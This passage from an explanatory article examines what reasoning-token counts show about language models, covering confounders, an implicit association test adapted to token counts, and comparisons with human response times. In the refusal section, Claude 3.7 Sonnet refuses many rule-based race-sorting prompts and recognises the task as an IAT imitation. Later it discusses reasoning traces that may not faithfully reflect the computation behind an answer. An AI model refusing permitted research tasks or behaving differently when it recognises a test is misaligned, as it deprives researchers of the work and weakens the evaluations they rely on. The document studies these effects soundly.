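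The gap in the first version of the example is larger than GPT-5's, so a confounder of this kind could account for a gap of the size *Beyond Accuracy* found, though that doesn't prove it did. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* found that wrong answers take more tokens even among problems of similar difficulty. It also classified the readable traces of open-weight models and found that wrong attempts spent a larger share of their length exploring new approaches, while right ones spent a larger share on planning and checking. But two problems with similar difficulty ratings may not be equally hard for a particular model, so some confounding could remain.

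*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) makes a stricter comparison by measuring each trace's length against the average length of correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference on easy questions or the hardest ones, much as in the invented example, but it mattered on questions the model sometimes solved.

Token caps, like question difficulty, can distort these averages. *Medmarks* capped replies at about 32,000 tokens, and one model, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached the cap 13% of the time. If a study marks interrupted replies as wrong, the cap adds very long traces to the wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* avoids this by excluding interrupted replies, but that also removes some of the longest traces, probably on hard questions. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit a cap of 8,000 tokens on three of six calls. Akimitsu raised the cap to 32,000 and retried any call that still ran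 out, because the lost calls would have been mostly on the hardest problems.

A few extremely long replies can also dominate an average. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of token use by type of task, discarded one comparison because the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 generated 870,000 output tokens against 48,000 for the reasoning version, probably because of a malfunction such as endless repetition. McCoy and colleagues used medians, which are much less sensitive to such outliers. Repeating calls also helps, because identical requests can produce different counts. Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same prompt twice with its randomness setting at zero, and the two reasoning token counts differed by about 13%.

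### Why a token count is a bad control

Akimitsu warns against trying to solve the problem by comparing only replies with similar token counts, or by adding the count to a regression as a control variable. The main experiment in *Wrong and More Confident* inserted an irrelevant passage, a red herring, into each economics problem and compared the answers with those to the original problem. The red herring can change the reasoning count, because the count is part of the model's response to the problem it received. Economists call a variable that the treatment can change a bad control.

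Another invented example shows the danger. Suppose a red herring adds 300 tokens to the reasoning and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points on every problem:

| Problem | Version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Original | 500 | 90% |
| Easy | Red herring | 800 | 75% |
| Hard | Original | 800 | 60% |
| Hard | Red herring | 1,100 | 45% |

A researcher who compares only the replies with 800 tokens finds 75% accuracy with the red herring and 60% without it. The red herring seems to raise accuracy by 15 points, though it actually lowers it by 15, because matching on length compares easy problems that contain a red herring with hard problems that don't.

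Akimitsu instead recorded whether each model used hidden reasoning by default, which the red herring can't change, and compared how much accuracy each group of models lost. The drop was 11.4 points for models that reasoned by default, 12.8 for those that could reason but didn't, and 13.9 for those with no reasoning mode. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Even a large difference would have been hard to attribute to reasoning, because the models in each group also differ in many other ways.

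Akimitsu's experiment also shows that errors can increase without any visible change in token counts. Among the models that reasoned by default, the red herring changed the reasoning token count by about −1%, with a margin of error of roughly 10%. A company that monitored only token counts would probably have missed the drop in accuracy. The result is also evidence against the idea that wrong answers are long because being wrong makes a model reason for longer, at least for this kind of mistake.

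### What counts can test without an experiment

Recorded token counts can show that a provider billed for hidden reasoning on a call and, given enough calls, that one task uses more tokens than another with the same model and setting. Explaining the difference takes further evidence. The task that uses more tokens may be harder, or it may need more writing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that models often write disproportionately long traces for simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. Ranking tasks by difficulty from token counts alone would therefore put some simple problems near the top.

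Counts can also help predict errors without explaining them. In the example with 200 questions, 70% of the answers with 1,000 tokens are wrong, compared with 10% of those with 200 tokens, so a user could reasonably double-check the long ones. But finding out whether the model would have done better by stopping earlier requires an experiment that varies the amount of reasoning on the same questions. Experiments are also needed to test whether a longer trace caused a better answer, or whether a particular feature of a prompt caused the longer trace.

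Comparisons between models have the same limitation, and their results depend heavily on the task. Across Akimitsu's 38 models, those that generated more tokens tended to be more accurate on the economics exam, with a rank correlation of 0.76. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, found the opposite in ten closed models, with a correlation of −0.70 between reasoning tokens and the pass rate. But in the same study, raising the effort setting from low to high rarely made an individual model worse. Five of the ten improved significantly, four didn't change, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse. Its pass rate fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, as it repeated its reasoning in loops and usually ran out of the 20 steps allowed.

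## An implicit association test that uses token counts as response times

A controlled experiment avoids many of these confounders by keeping the questions the same and changing one instruction. Lee and Lai did this in the study that showed that o3-mini's counts are rounded. They adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to measure how strongly people link two ideas, by recording a model's reasoning token count instead of a person's response time.

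### How the human test works

In the human test, people sort words or faces into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In the first main round of the race version, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words. In the second, the faces swap keys. Most people are faster in the first round, called compatible, than in the second, called incompatible. Half the participants usually do the rounds in the opposite order, so that practice doesn't favor either pairing.

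Since the same person sees the same faces and words in both rounds, the difference in speed should come from the pairing. In a plain-language account of their study, Lee and Lai compare the slow round to driving in a city where green means stop. Drivers would hesitate because they had already learned that green means go, and a longer hesitation would indicate that they had learned it better.

Psychologists disagree about what the learned link represents. They traditionally interpreted a slow incompatible round as a sign of an unconscious attitude, as Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. But IAT scores correlate only weakly with the views people report. A newer account holds that people learn which things tend to occur together around them, so a score can reflect a common stereotype that the person rejects.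 This account also fits language models, which learn from which words occur together.

### The version for reasoning models

A model doesn't remember earlier API calls, so Lee and Lai's Reasoning Model Implicit Association Test (RM-IAT) repeats the word lists and sorting rule in every prompt. The prompt for the career test lists eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words, then gives the rule. In the compatible condition the rule is "always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family", and in the incompatible condition it is the reverse. The prompt ends with a single name, such as Steve, and asks the model to reply with only "career" or "family". The rule determines the answer, so the model doesn't need to give an opinion.

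Two of the ten tests involve no social groups. In these, the model sorts flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, as pleasant or unpleasant. Three use names typical of European and African Americans, three concern gender, one concerns age, and one concerns whether mental and physical illnesses are temporary or permanent. Lee and Lai had Claude 3.5 write 20 phrasings of the final request and sent every word in every phrasing under both rules. The career test therefore took 16 names × 20 phrasings × 2 rules = 640 calls, and all ten tests took 12,920 calls per model.

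For each test they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements:

tokens = baseline + phrasing shift + condition effect + random variation

The phrasing shift accounts for differences in typical trace length among the 20 phrasings. The condition effect is the number of extra tokens under the incompatible rule. For o3-mini on the career test, the baseline was 69.8 tokens and the condition effect was 28.8.

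The equation has no similar shift for the word being sorted, and the 640 calls use only 16 names, so the analysis probably overstates how well the result would hold for other names. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) reports a related test on newer models that includes a shift for each word.

Another weakness is that the 20 phrasings change only the final request, while the rule's wording stays the same. In the career prompt, the lists come in the order men, women, career, family. The compatible rule pairs the first group with the first topic and the second group with the second topic, while the incompatible rule crosses them, which might lengthen a trace regardless of stereotypes. If the other prompts use the same order, the illness test is some evidence against this, because o3-mini's token counts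 barely differed between the two rules there.

### What the counts showed

On average, o3-mini used 53.33% more reasoning tokens in the incompatible condition. The increase ranged from 0.6% on the illness test to 142% on instruments and weapons, and it was significant in nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 had a significant increase in eight tests. The two open-weight models that Lee and Lai ran themselves, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, gave similar results.

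Lee and Lai also report each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means that the compatible condition used more tokens. For o3-mini on instruments and weapons, the averages were 59.2 and 143.5 tokens and the standard deviation was about 67, so d = 84.3 / 67 = 1.26. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B |
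|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.45 |
| Instruments and weapons | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.84 |
| Race, first test | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.32 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Race, second test | 0.64 | 0.21 | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Race, third test | 0.65 | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Gender and career | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Gender and mathematics | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.74 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
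| Gender and science | 1.05 | 0.28 | −0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Illness | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Age | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Lee and Lai print 0.34 for DeepSeek-R1 on age, but their own averages and standard deviations give the 0.46 shown here.

The smaller effects in the table are less stable than they look. Lee and Lai ran DeepSeek-R1 twice because they hadn't saved its reasoning text the first time. The extra tokens on the instruments and weapons test were almost identical in the two runs, at 53.5 and 53.8. On the age test they rose from 8.7 to 25.1, and the third race test was significant only in the first run.

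The token counts reported for o3-mini were all multiples of 64, so an average of 59.2 is possible only if some replies had a count of zero. The model apparently sometimes skipped reasoning on the easiest pairings, so part of the measured effect is probably a change in how often it reasoned at all.

### Refusals

Models sometimes refused to sort the word. DeepSeek-R1 did so once, o3-mini 761 times (5.89% of calls) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2,756 times (21.33%). Nearly all of these refusals came from the race tests. Lee and Lai left them out of the main analysis because a refusal isn't a categorization.

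But o3-mini's refusals were far longer than its answers, and about 85% of them came in the incompatible condition. On the race tests, it refused 22% of incompatible prompts and 4% of compatible ones. Leaving out the refusals removed many of the longest traces from the incompatible condition and made the gap between conditions look smaller. When Lee and Lai included them, o3-mini's effect sizes on the three race tests rose from 0.64–0.72 to about 0.8.

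Neither figure is clearly the right one. Excluding the refusals limits the comparison to the prompts o3-mini answered, and these differ between conditions. Including them adds tokens from the reasoning that led to a refusal, which don't measure the effort of sorting a name.

Claude refused about 79% of the compatible race prompts, which ask it to link African American names with unpleasant words, and 15% of the incompatible ones. The main analysis therefore compares about a fifth of its compatible replies with most of its incompatible ones. Lee and Lai report that adding the refusals back made no substantial difference, but the refusals seem to have been left out of that calculation too. For the first race test, both versions give d = −0.32 with a margin of error of 0.12. Adding 1,404 refusals to 1,596 answers should have cut the margin to about 0.07, the margin for DeepSeek-R1, which answered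 all 3,000 prompts.

Cohen and Kincaid criticize earlier IAT adaptations for mixing refusals with wrong answers. They first estimate how often a model gives a valid answer, then measure the effect of the pairing only among valid answers. This worked well in their gender tests because more than 98% of answers were valid and that rate didn't depend on the pairing. In Lee and Lai's race tests the rate did depend on the pairing, so a two-stage analysis would reveal the difference in rates without removing its effect on the token counts.

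### What Claude's readable reasoning adds

In all six race and gender tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens in the compatible condition, where the rule matched the stereotype. On the career test, it averaged 280 tokens in that condition and 213 when the rule didn't match. A reader might conclude from the counts alone that Claude associates women with careers and men with family.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned readable reasoning, which supports a different explanation. Claude was apparently using tokens to consider whether it should do the task. In one race trace, it wrote that it had to be "very careful", that the labels would reinforce racist stereotypes, and that the request looked like an imitation of the IAT. The term "IAT" appeared in 1,672 of its traces, or 16.45% of those that ended in an answer, compared with seven of DeepSeek-R1's.

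Claude's recognition of the test may well explain some of the reversal on race. Lee and Lai first attributed the reversal to this recognition, which they said occurred mainly in the compatible condition. Among the race prompts Claude answered, the term appeared in roughly 69% of compatible traces and 48% of incompatible ones. The raw counts in their later breakdown, 441 compatible traces and 1,231 incompatible ones, seem to contradict their explanation, but Claude had refused most of the compatible race prompts.

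It can't explain the gender reversals, which are the largest, because only two gender traces contain the term and Claude refused just 13 of 1,920 gender prompts. A topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together, gives better evidence for these tests. One of the four topics it found centered on words such as "bias", "stereotype" and "racial". Lee and Lai put that topic's share at 88% for Claude and at 3.3% or less for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B. Their abstract now connects the reversal with this focus on bias.

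The topic model's results are inconclusive even for Claude. When Claude reasoned about bias, it used more tokens in the incompatible condition, the opposite of its overall pattern. Lee and Lai also conclude that the bias topic can't explain why the other models, which rarely mentioned bias, produced longer traces in the incompatible condition.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check o3-mini's reasoning in the same way. Its traces on compatible race prompts averaged between 246 and 330 tokens, compared with 59 to 124 on compatible prompts in the other seven tests. Like Claude, o3-mini may have been reasoning about whether the race task was acceptable, or it may have had more trouble sorting the names.

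### Association, conflict or caution

Lee and Lai interpret the extra tokens as the effort of processing information that contradicts learned associations. The flower test is their best evidence. No model refused it, and calling a tulip unpleasant harms nobody, so caution probably doesn't explain the extra tokens. The test produced one of the two largest effects in DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, and people show the same effect. But if flowers and instruments produce larger effects than race in every model, a high token count alone is not a sign of social prejudice.

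An alternative explanation is that any instruction that goes against habit takes more steps to follow. A model told to call tulips unpleasant may restate the rule, remark that it is unusual and check the answer again. Another topic in Lee and Lai's analysis was characterized by the words "even", "though", "link" and "usual", which would fit such remarks. But they didn't consider that topic interpretable, and they don't report whether it was more common in the incompatible condition.

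Models have trouble with conflicts unrelated to social groups. In the Stroop task, the word "purple" might appear in orange ink, and the correct answer is orange. According to *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy fell from 93% when word and color matched to 56% when they didn't, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used the flanker task, which requires attending to the middle letter in a string such as BBCBB. The models assigned a lower probability to the correct answer when the surrounding letters conflicted with it, even when they answered correctly. A reasoning model might well respond to this uncertainty by writing more.

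The association and conflict explanations overlap, because a rule can go against a habit only if the model has that habit, but they differ in what the size of the effect means. If the token count measures association, Qwen-3 8B's larger effect for flowers means it links flowers with pleasantness more strongly than o3-mini does. If the count measures the extra reasoning that odd instructions cause, Qwen may just check its work more.

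The comparison with human response times also has a conceptual weakness, because the human test requires speed to measure associations before people can correct them by deliberating, whereas a reasoning trace is written-out deliberation. Lee and Lai acknowledge that their models had no time pressure and suggest repeating the test with a tight token cap. Apsel and Jones treat written reasoning as the counterpart of explicit thought, and found less bias in some models with reasoning switched on.

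### Later studies and missing controls

The closest later studies measure answers rather than token counts, so they haven't replicated the token result. Cohen and Kincaid found that Claude Sonnet 4 followed the incompatible rule 8.6 percentage points less often than the compatible one on gender and career. The gap was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, too small to distinguish from zero. In the earlier token study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer tokens under the incompatible rule on the same topic. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that token counts and errors may not show bias in the same direction.

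Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found bias in the answers of all ten models they tested, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions. No comparable evidence links Lee and Lai's token gaps to decisions. Their paper is a preprint, and Sciety, a site that collects preprint reviews, lists no reviews of it.

Three more tests would help separate the explanations, and one of them could use material from Apsel and Jones. Models and people rate words such as "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, and models' word choices reflect this. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

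| Additional test | Learned association | Instruction against habit | Caution about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort "cause" as pleasant and "restore" as unpleasant | More tokens than the reverse | Little difference, since neither rule looks odd | No difference |
| Answer "odd" for even numbers | No prediction about attitudes | More tokens than for correct labels | No difference |
| Sort invented names, with no known group, as a neutral baseline | Incompatible condition above the baseline | Incompatible condition above the baseline | Whichever condition seems offensive above the baseline |

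The neutral baseline would be especially useful for Claude, because with only two conditions, a gap of 67 tokens on the career test could mean that the stereotyped rule lengthened the reasoning or that the other rule shortened it. Cohen and Kincaid's check is also worth copying. They shuffled the condition labels and confirmed that the effect disappeared, though this only rules out chance and an uneven mix of words. All three tests would be easiest to interpret on open-weight models, where researchers could read the extra tokens before applying the method to a model that hides them.

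## Comparing token counts with human response times

Lee and Lai's test treats a model's token count as the counterpart of a person's response time. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested that comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by giving the same ordinary reasoning problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1. The model produced longer traces on the problems that took people longer.

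The preprint by de Varda and colleagues covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in PNAS in November 2025 covered seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new one. They measured people's response times in milliseconds but counted tokens for the model, because its processing time depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The counts come from DeepSeek-R1's readable traces, and five other open-weight models gave similar results.

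### Two correlations that answer different questions

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports main results of 0.57 and 0.97 as correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The 0.57 is the average of seven correlations, one for each task. Within each task, de Varda and colleagues correlated people's average response time on each problem with the model's token count. This shows whether, for example, the syllogisms that people find slow also draw longer traces. For the 0.97, they averaged the response times and token counts over each task and correlated the seven pairs of averages, which shows whether the kinds of problem that take people longest also take the model the most tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and models, and the ARC challenge was the most demanding.

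The correlation across tasks can be almost perfect even when the correlation within every task is zero, as in this invented example:

| Task | People's times on three problems | Tokens on the same problems | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2, 3 and 4 seconds | 110, 80 and 110 | 3 seconds, 100 tokens |
| Syllogisms | 10, 11 and 12 seconds | 510, 480 and 510 | 11 seconds, 500 tokens |
| Grid puzzles | 30, 31 and 32 seconds | 2,010, 1,980 and 2,010 | 31 seconds, 2,000 tokens |

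The three pairs of averages correlate at more than 0.99. A model that had learned only a typical length for each kind of problem would produce similar counts, so the 0.97 correlation is weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 responds to the difficulty of a particular problem. That correlation is also based on only seven points, and the tasks differ in more than difficulty. For instance, a grid puzzle takes longer than a sum to read and describe.

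The correlation within tasks is the stricter test. A correlation of 0.57 means the token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

### Whether the extra tokens do any work

In 2026 PNAS published three letters criticizing the study, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues. In the March letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that nobody had changed the length of the traces to test the effect. They did this with gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, using five conditions that included low, medium and high effort and one with the trace removed entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. They argue that if the tokens reflected human-like reasoning, adding tokens should have improved the answers and removing them should have made the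 answers worse.

They also looked at 12 sums from the original study. People took longer over two-digit numbers than over one-digit numbers, but gpt-oss-120b used a similar number of tokens for both. According to Hu and Wang, the letter also cites long traces for problems as trivial as 2 + 2.

De Varda and colleagues replied, in the words of their title, that traces "are linked to accuracy and capture key dimensions of problem complexity". Hu and Wang credit the reply with the idea that token counts grow with complexity but start from some minimum, so sums as easy as 2 + 2 seem to take more tokens than they should. The reply also prompted them to compare easier and harder sums that differed in one respect, such as whether the solver has to carry a digit, and the harder sums took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Vankov and colleagues could still be right about the two-digit sums if the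 increase is consistent but small.

The effort experiment tests whether the model needs its tokens, not whether it uses more of them on harder problems. A person with time to spare may check an easy sum twice, even if they would have been right without checking. The extra time is still part of how long they spent on the problem.

An average over a whole task can also hide a gain on its hardest problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort on 160 questions about short stories. Overall accuracy was similar, at 82.5% and 86.3%, but on the hardest third of the questions for people, accuracy rose from 53.8% at low effort to 69.2% at high effort.

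Vankov and colleagues also suggest that the correlation might come from training data in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, since a model may reproduce those lengths. But developers also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer and doesn't require a worked solution to copy.

An experiment that Hu and Wang cite compares the two kinds of training, using models that learned by imitating another reasoning model's traces. The imitators still wrote long traces, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copied lengths were the main source of the correlation, imitation should have preserved more of it. But 0.34 is well above zero, and developers often use imitation to make smaller models, so a difference in size could explain part of the drop.

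### Judgments with no correct answer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly uses problems with answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, so it's useful to know whether the match between token counts and human response times also appears on a task with no correct answer. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026; first posted in August 2025) tested this with content moderation. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy, for a total of 27,810 decisions.

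Six models judged the same pairs. For the three closed models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, Davidson used the token counts that the providers reported, and o3's were again multiples of 64. Davidson ran the three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi-VL and Qwen 3.5, on a university cluster.

Davidson set the difficulty in advance by randomly assigning each post one of seven levels of offensive language, from no slur to a racist slur. When only one post in a pair contains a racist slur, that usually determines the choice. When both contain the same slur, the decision depends on details such as the topic, the replies and who wrote the post. All the pairs had the same format and similar lengths, so the amount of text can't explain much of the difference.

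People took 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, while the models used from 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5) more tokens. The same pairs were therefore harder for both models and people, but by different amounts. Grok 4 used more than ten times as many tokens to compare a homophobic slur with a racist one as to compare a racist slur with no slur, while people took 26% longer.

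The correlation between token counts and people's times depended heavily on how Davidson grouped the decisions:

| Decisions averaged by | Number of groups | Correlation, across the six models | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 27,071 single decisions | 0.15 to 0.19 | not estimated |
| Slurs, topics and users' identities | 4,284 | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Slurs and topics | 420 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.88 |
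| Slurs | 28 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last column is an estimate of how well a perfect predictor could do, given that human response times are noisy. Davidson split each group's decisions at random into two halves and measured how closely the halves' average times agreed. If the halves correlate at h, the highest possible correlation is

√(2h / (1 + h)).

The groups in the second row contain only about six decisions each, and a ceiling of 0.43 means their halves correlated at about 0.10. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.41 are strong compared with that ceiling.

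There is no such estimate for single decisions, because only one person judged each pair. But Davidson calculated that a predictor capturing the separate effect of every feature varied in the posts would correlate with single response times at about 0.26, so correlations of 0.15 to 0.19 are not as weak as they look. Much of the variation in how quickly someone clicks comes from reading speed, attention and other factors unrelated to the posts.

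Averaging alone can't explain the rise. When Davidson sorted the decisions into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed between 0.14 and 0.19, because random groups average away differences in difficulty along with the noise. Token counts therefore predict well which kinds of decision people find slow, but they are a poor guide to how long one person will take over one decision.

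The match on a task without correct answers makes it less likely that the models had memorized suitable lengths for particular problems. Davidson concedes that they may have learned a general habit of writing more about close comparisons, but token counts would still indicate which comparisons are close.

### Separating thinking time from reading time

People answer long questions more slowly partly because they have more to read, and a model may write more about a long question because it has more to restate. Token counts and response times could therefore rise together even if neither reflected difficulty. Arthur's September 2026 study addresses this problem directly.

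Each question gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The reader chooses between Alec jumping up in front of everyone and his phone ringing during a performance. Each of 120 people answered 40 of the 160 questions. The two explanations differed in length by at most one word, but whole questions ranged from 19 to 70 words, and question length correlated with response time at 0.67.

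Arthur therefore reports partial correlations, which remove the effect of a third variable. If T is the token count, R the response time and L the length of the question, all on a logarithmic scale, then

partial correlation = (r_TR − r_TL × r_RL) / √((1 − r_TL²) × (1 − r_RL²)),

where r_TR is the ordinary correlation between tokens and time, and r_TL and r_RL are their correlations with length. Suppose that token counts correlated with length at 0.60. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 between tokens and time, and an ordinary correlation of 0.40 would become a partial correlation of zero.

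After this adjustment, the correlation was still positive and significant for all seven open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. Arthur compares these results with de Varda and colleagues' correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. Davidson gives 0.34 as the lowest of de Varda and colleagues' seven within-task correlations, so Arthur or Davidson may be quoting a different analysis.

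Arthur chose questions that ask for the best explanation instead of a logical deduction because their form doesn't reveal their difficulty. A model might learn that syllogisms with "some A are not B" usually come with longer solutions than those with "all A are B", and write more without doing harder reasoning. The two explanations of Alec's story offer no such cue. Models and people also tended to fail on the same questions. People got 82.5% right on the questions DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

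Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary language model from which DeepSeek built R1, by asking it to think step by step and counting its whole output. V3's token counts had a correlation of 0.20 with human times, compared with 0.33 for R1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some of R1's match with human times may therefore come from what any language model learns about everyday situations, and not from training to reason. Arthur expects the gap to widen on harder problems that depend less on common sense.

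Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times on every question at the randomness setting its developer recommends and averaged the token counts. The correlation with human response times rose to about 0.55, from 0.41 for a single run without randomness, and took 19 runs to become stable. A study that records one count per question will therefore tend to understate the correlation.

### Where the match breaks down

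A model and a person can respond to difficulty in the same way only if they find the same things difficult. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, October 2026) used a task where this is doubtful. Pseudowords are invented strings that look like real words. People can still guess at their meanings from familiar fragments. For example, an English speaker might associate an invented word containing "gl" with light because of "glitter" and "glow".

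Chen and colleagues gave the closed model o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 two existing experiments, each of which had tested 60 Italian speakers on 50 questions. In one, people chose which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word. In the other, they chose which of two real words was closer to a pseudoword. The researchers used two versions of the prompt and ran each combination of model, experiment and prompt three times.

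Token counts correlated significantly with people's response times in only one of o4-mini's four combinations (correlation 0.28, p = 0.046) and in none of DeepSeek-R1's. This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). o4-mini also used more tokens on questions that divided people more evenly, but only in the second experiment (correlations 0.34 and 0.29). DeepSeek-R1 showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues conclude that token counts had no consistent relation to human difficulty on this task.

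The study could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 50 questions, it would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about 70% of the time. If OpenAI was still rounding o4-mini's token counts to multiples of 64, the rounding would have added noise, especially on short traces.

The weak result may have a deeper cause, since o4-mini apparently had little basis for its answers to many of the questions. It gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16% to 32% of the questions, depending on the experiment and prompt, and three coin flips would agree 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tokenizer may hide the fragments that people use. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps a real Italian suffix whole, but it cuts "silargloipe" into four pieces with no clear meaning. If the tokenizer hides what makes a pseudoword easy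 for people, there is no reason to expect the model to use fewer tokens on it.

### Carrying results from readable traces to hidden ones

The four studies rest on two kinds of count:

| Study | Models | Source of the counts | Correlation with human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Varda and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Readable traces | 0.57 on average within tasks, 0.97 across tasks |
| Davidson | Gemma 4, Kimi-VL, Qwen 3.5 | Readable traces | 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, 0.85 to 0.93 for 28 groups |
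| Davidson | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Providers' reports | Within the same ranges |
| Arthur | Seven open-weight models | Readable traces | 0.23 to 0.55, adjusted for length |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Readable traces | Not significant in any of four tests |
| Chen and colleagues | o4-mini | Providers' reports | Significant in one of four tests |

A closed model may not behave like an open-weight one, so the safest way to extend a finding is to repeat the test on the closed model. Davidson did this by having all six models judge the same posts. Davidson therefore observed the match between human response times and token counts directly in o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, without having to assume that they resemble DeepSeek-R1.

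The observation still assumes that a longer trace gets a higher reported count. Rounding has little effect here because o3's counts varied widely, averaging 304 tokens with a standard deviation of 242.

Using DeepSeek-R1's long traces to explain o3's extra tokens assumes that both models use those tokens the same way. Even if DeepSeek-R1's long traces compare more details, o3's may not. In Lee and Lai's test, Claude often used its tokens to consider whether to do the task at all, which DeepSeek-R1 rarely did.

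Davidson could check the content of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning only through its reasoning summaries, 200 of which were read by three raters. When both posts contained the same slur, 95% of the summaries mentioned the posts' topic, compared with 78% when the slurs differed. They were also more likely to mention replies and likes. This supports the idea that Gemini considered more details when the slurs were the same. But the summaries may leave out what took up most of the tokens.

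According to Hu and Wang, Yueqing Hu's 2026 letter to PNAS argues that even a readable trace may be "performative scaffolding", meaning text that influences what the model writes next without faithfully representing the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can measure processing effort even if the trace isn't faithful. They compare traces to people's spoken accounts of their own thinking, which psychologists also don't treat as a transparent record.

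The reply fits what de Varda told MIT News when the study came out. Traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the computation probably doesn't take place in words. The reply also makes sense mechanically, because the model has to run once for every token it writes, whatever the token means. But it narrows the claim. If the words need not reflect the computation, a longer trace shows only that the model did more computing before it answered, not that it considered more possibilities or checked its work more often.

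### Similar costs from different methods

Marin Dujmović's letter, published in January 2026, objects to using the correlation to infer how a model thinks. According to Hu and Wang, the letter compares a bird with a car. Both take longer to cover a longer distance, so their travel times might correlate almost perfectly, even though a bird flies and a car rolls on wheels.

De Varda and colleagues replied that they were presenting the match as a robust empirical finding that needs explaining, and weren't claiming a shared mechanism. They acknowledged that more evidence was needed. Hu and Wang describe their position as a claim at the "rational" level, about how a system should spend effort given the demands of a problem, rather than at the "algorithmic" level, about the steps it takes. MIT News reports that the researchers still wanted to know whether models represent information as the brain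 does.

Two people's response times can correlate strongly even if they solve problems in different ways. Suppose one person multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the written method taught in school. Both take longer to work out 12 × 47 than 12 × 3, and over many such problems their times would rise and fall together. The correlation would correctly show that both find larger multipliers harder. To discover that their methods differ, a researcher would have to choose a problem on which the methods should take very different amounts of time, such as 12 × 100, which takes almost no effort with the written method but 99 steps by repeated addition.

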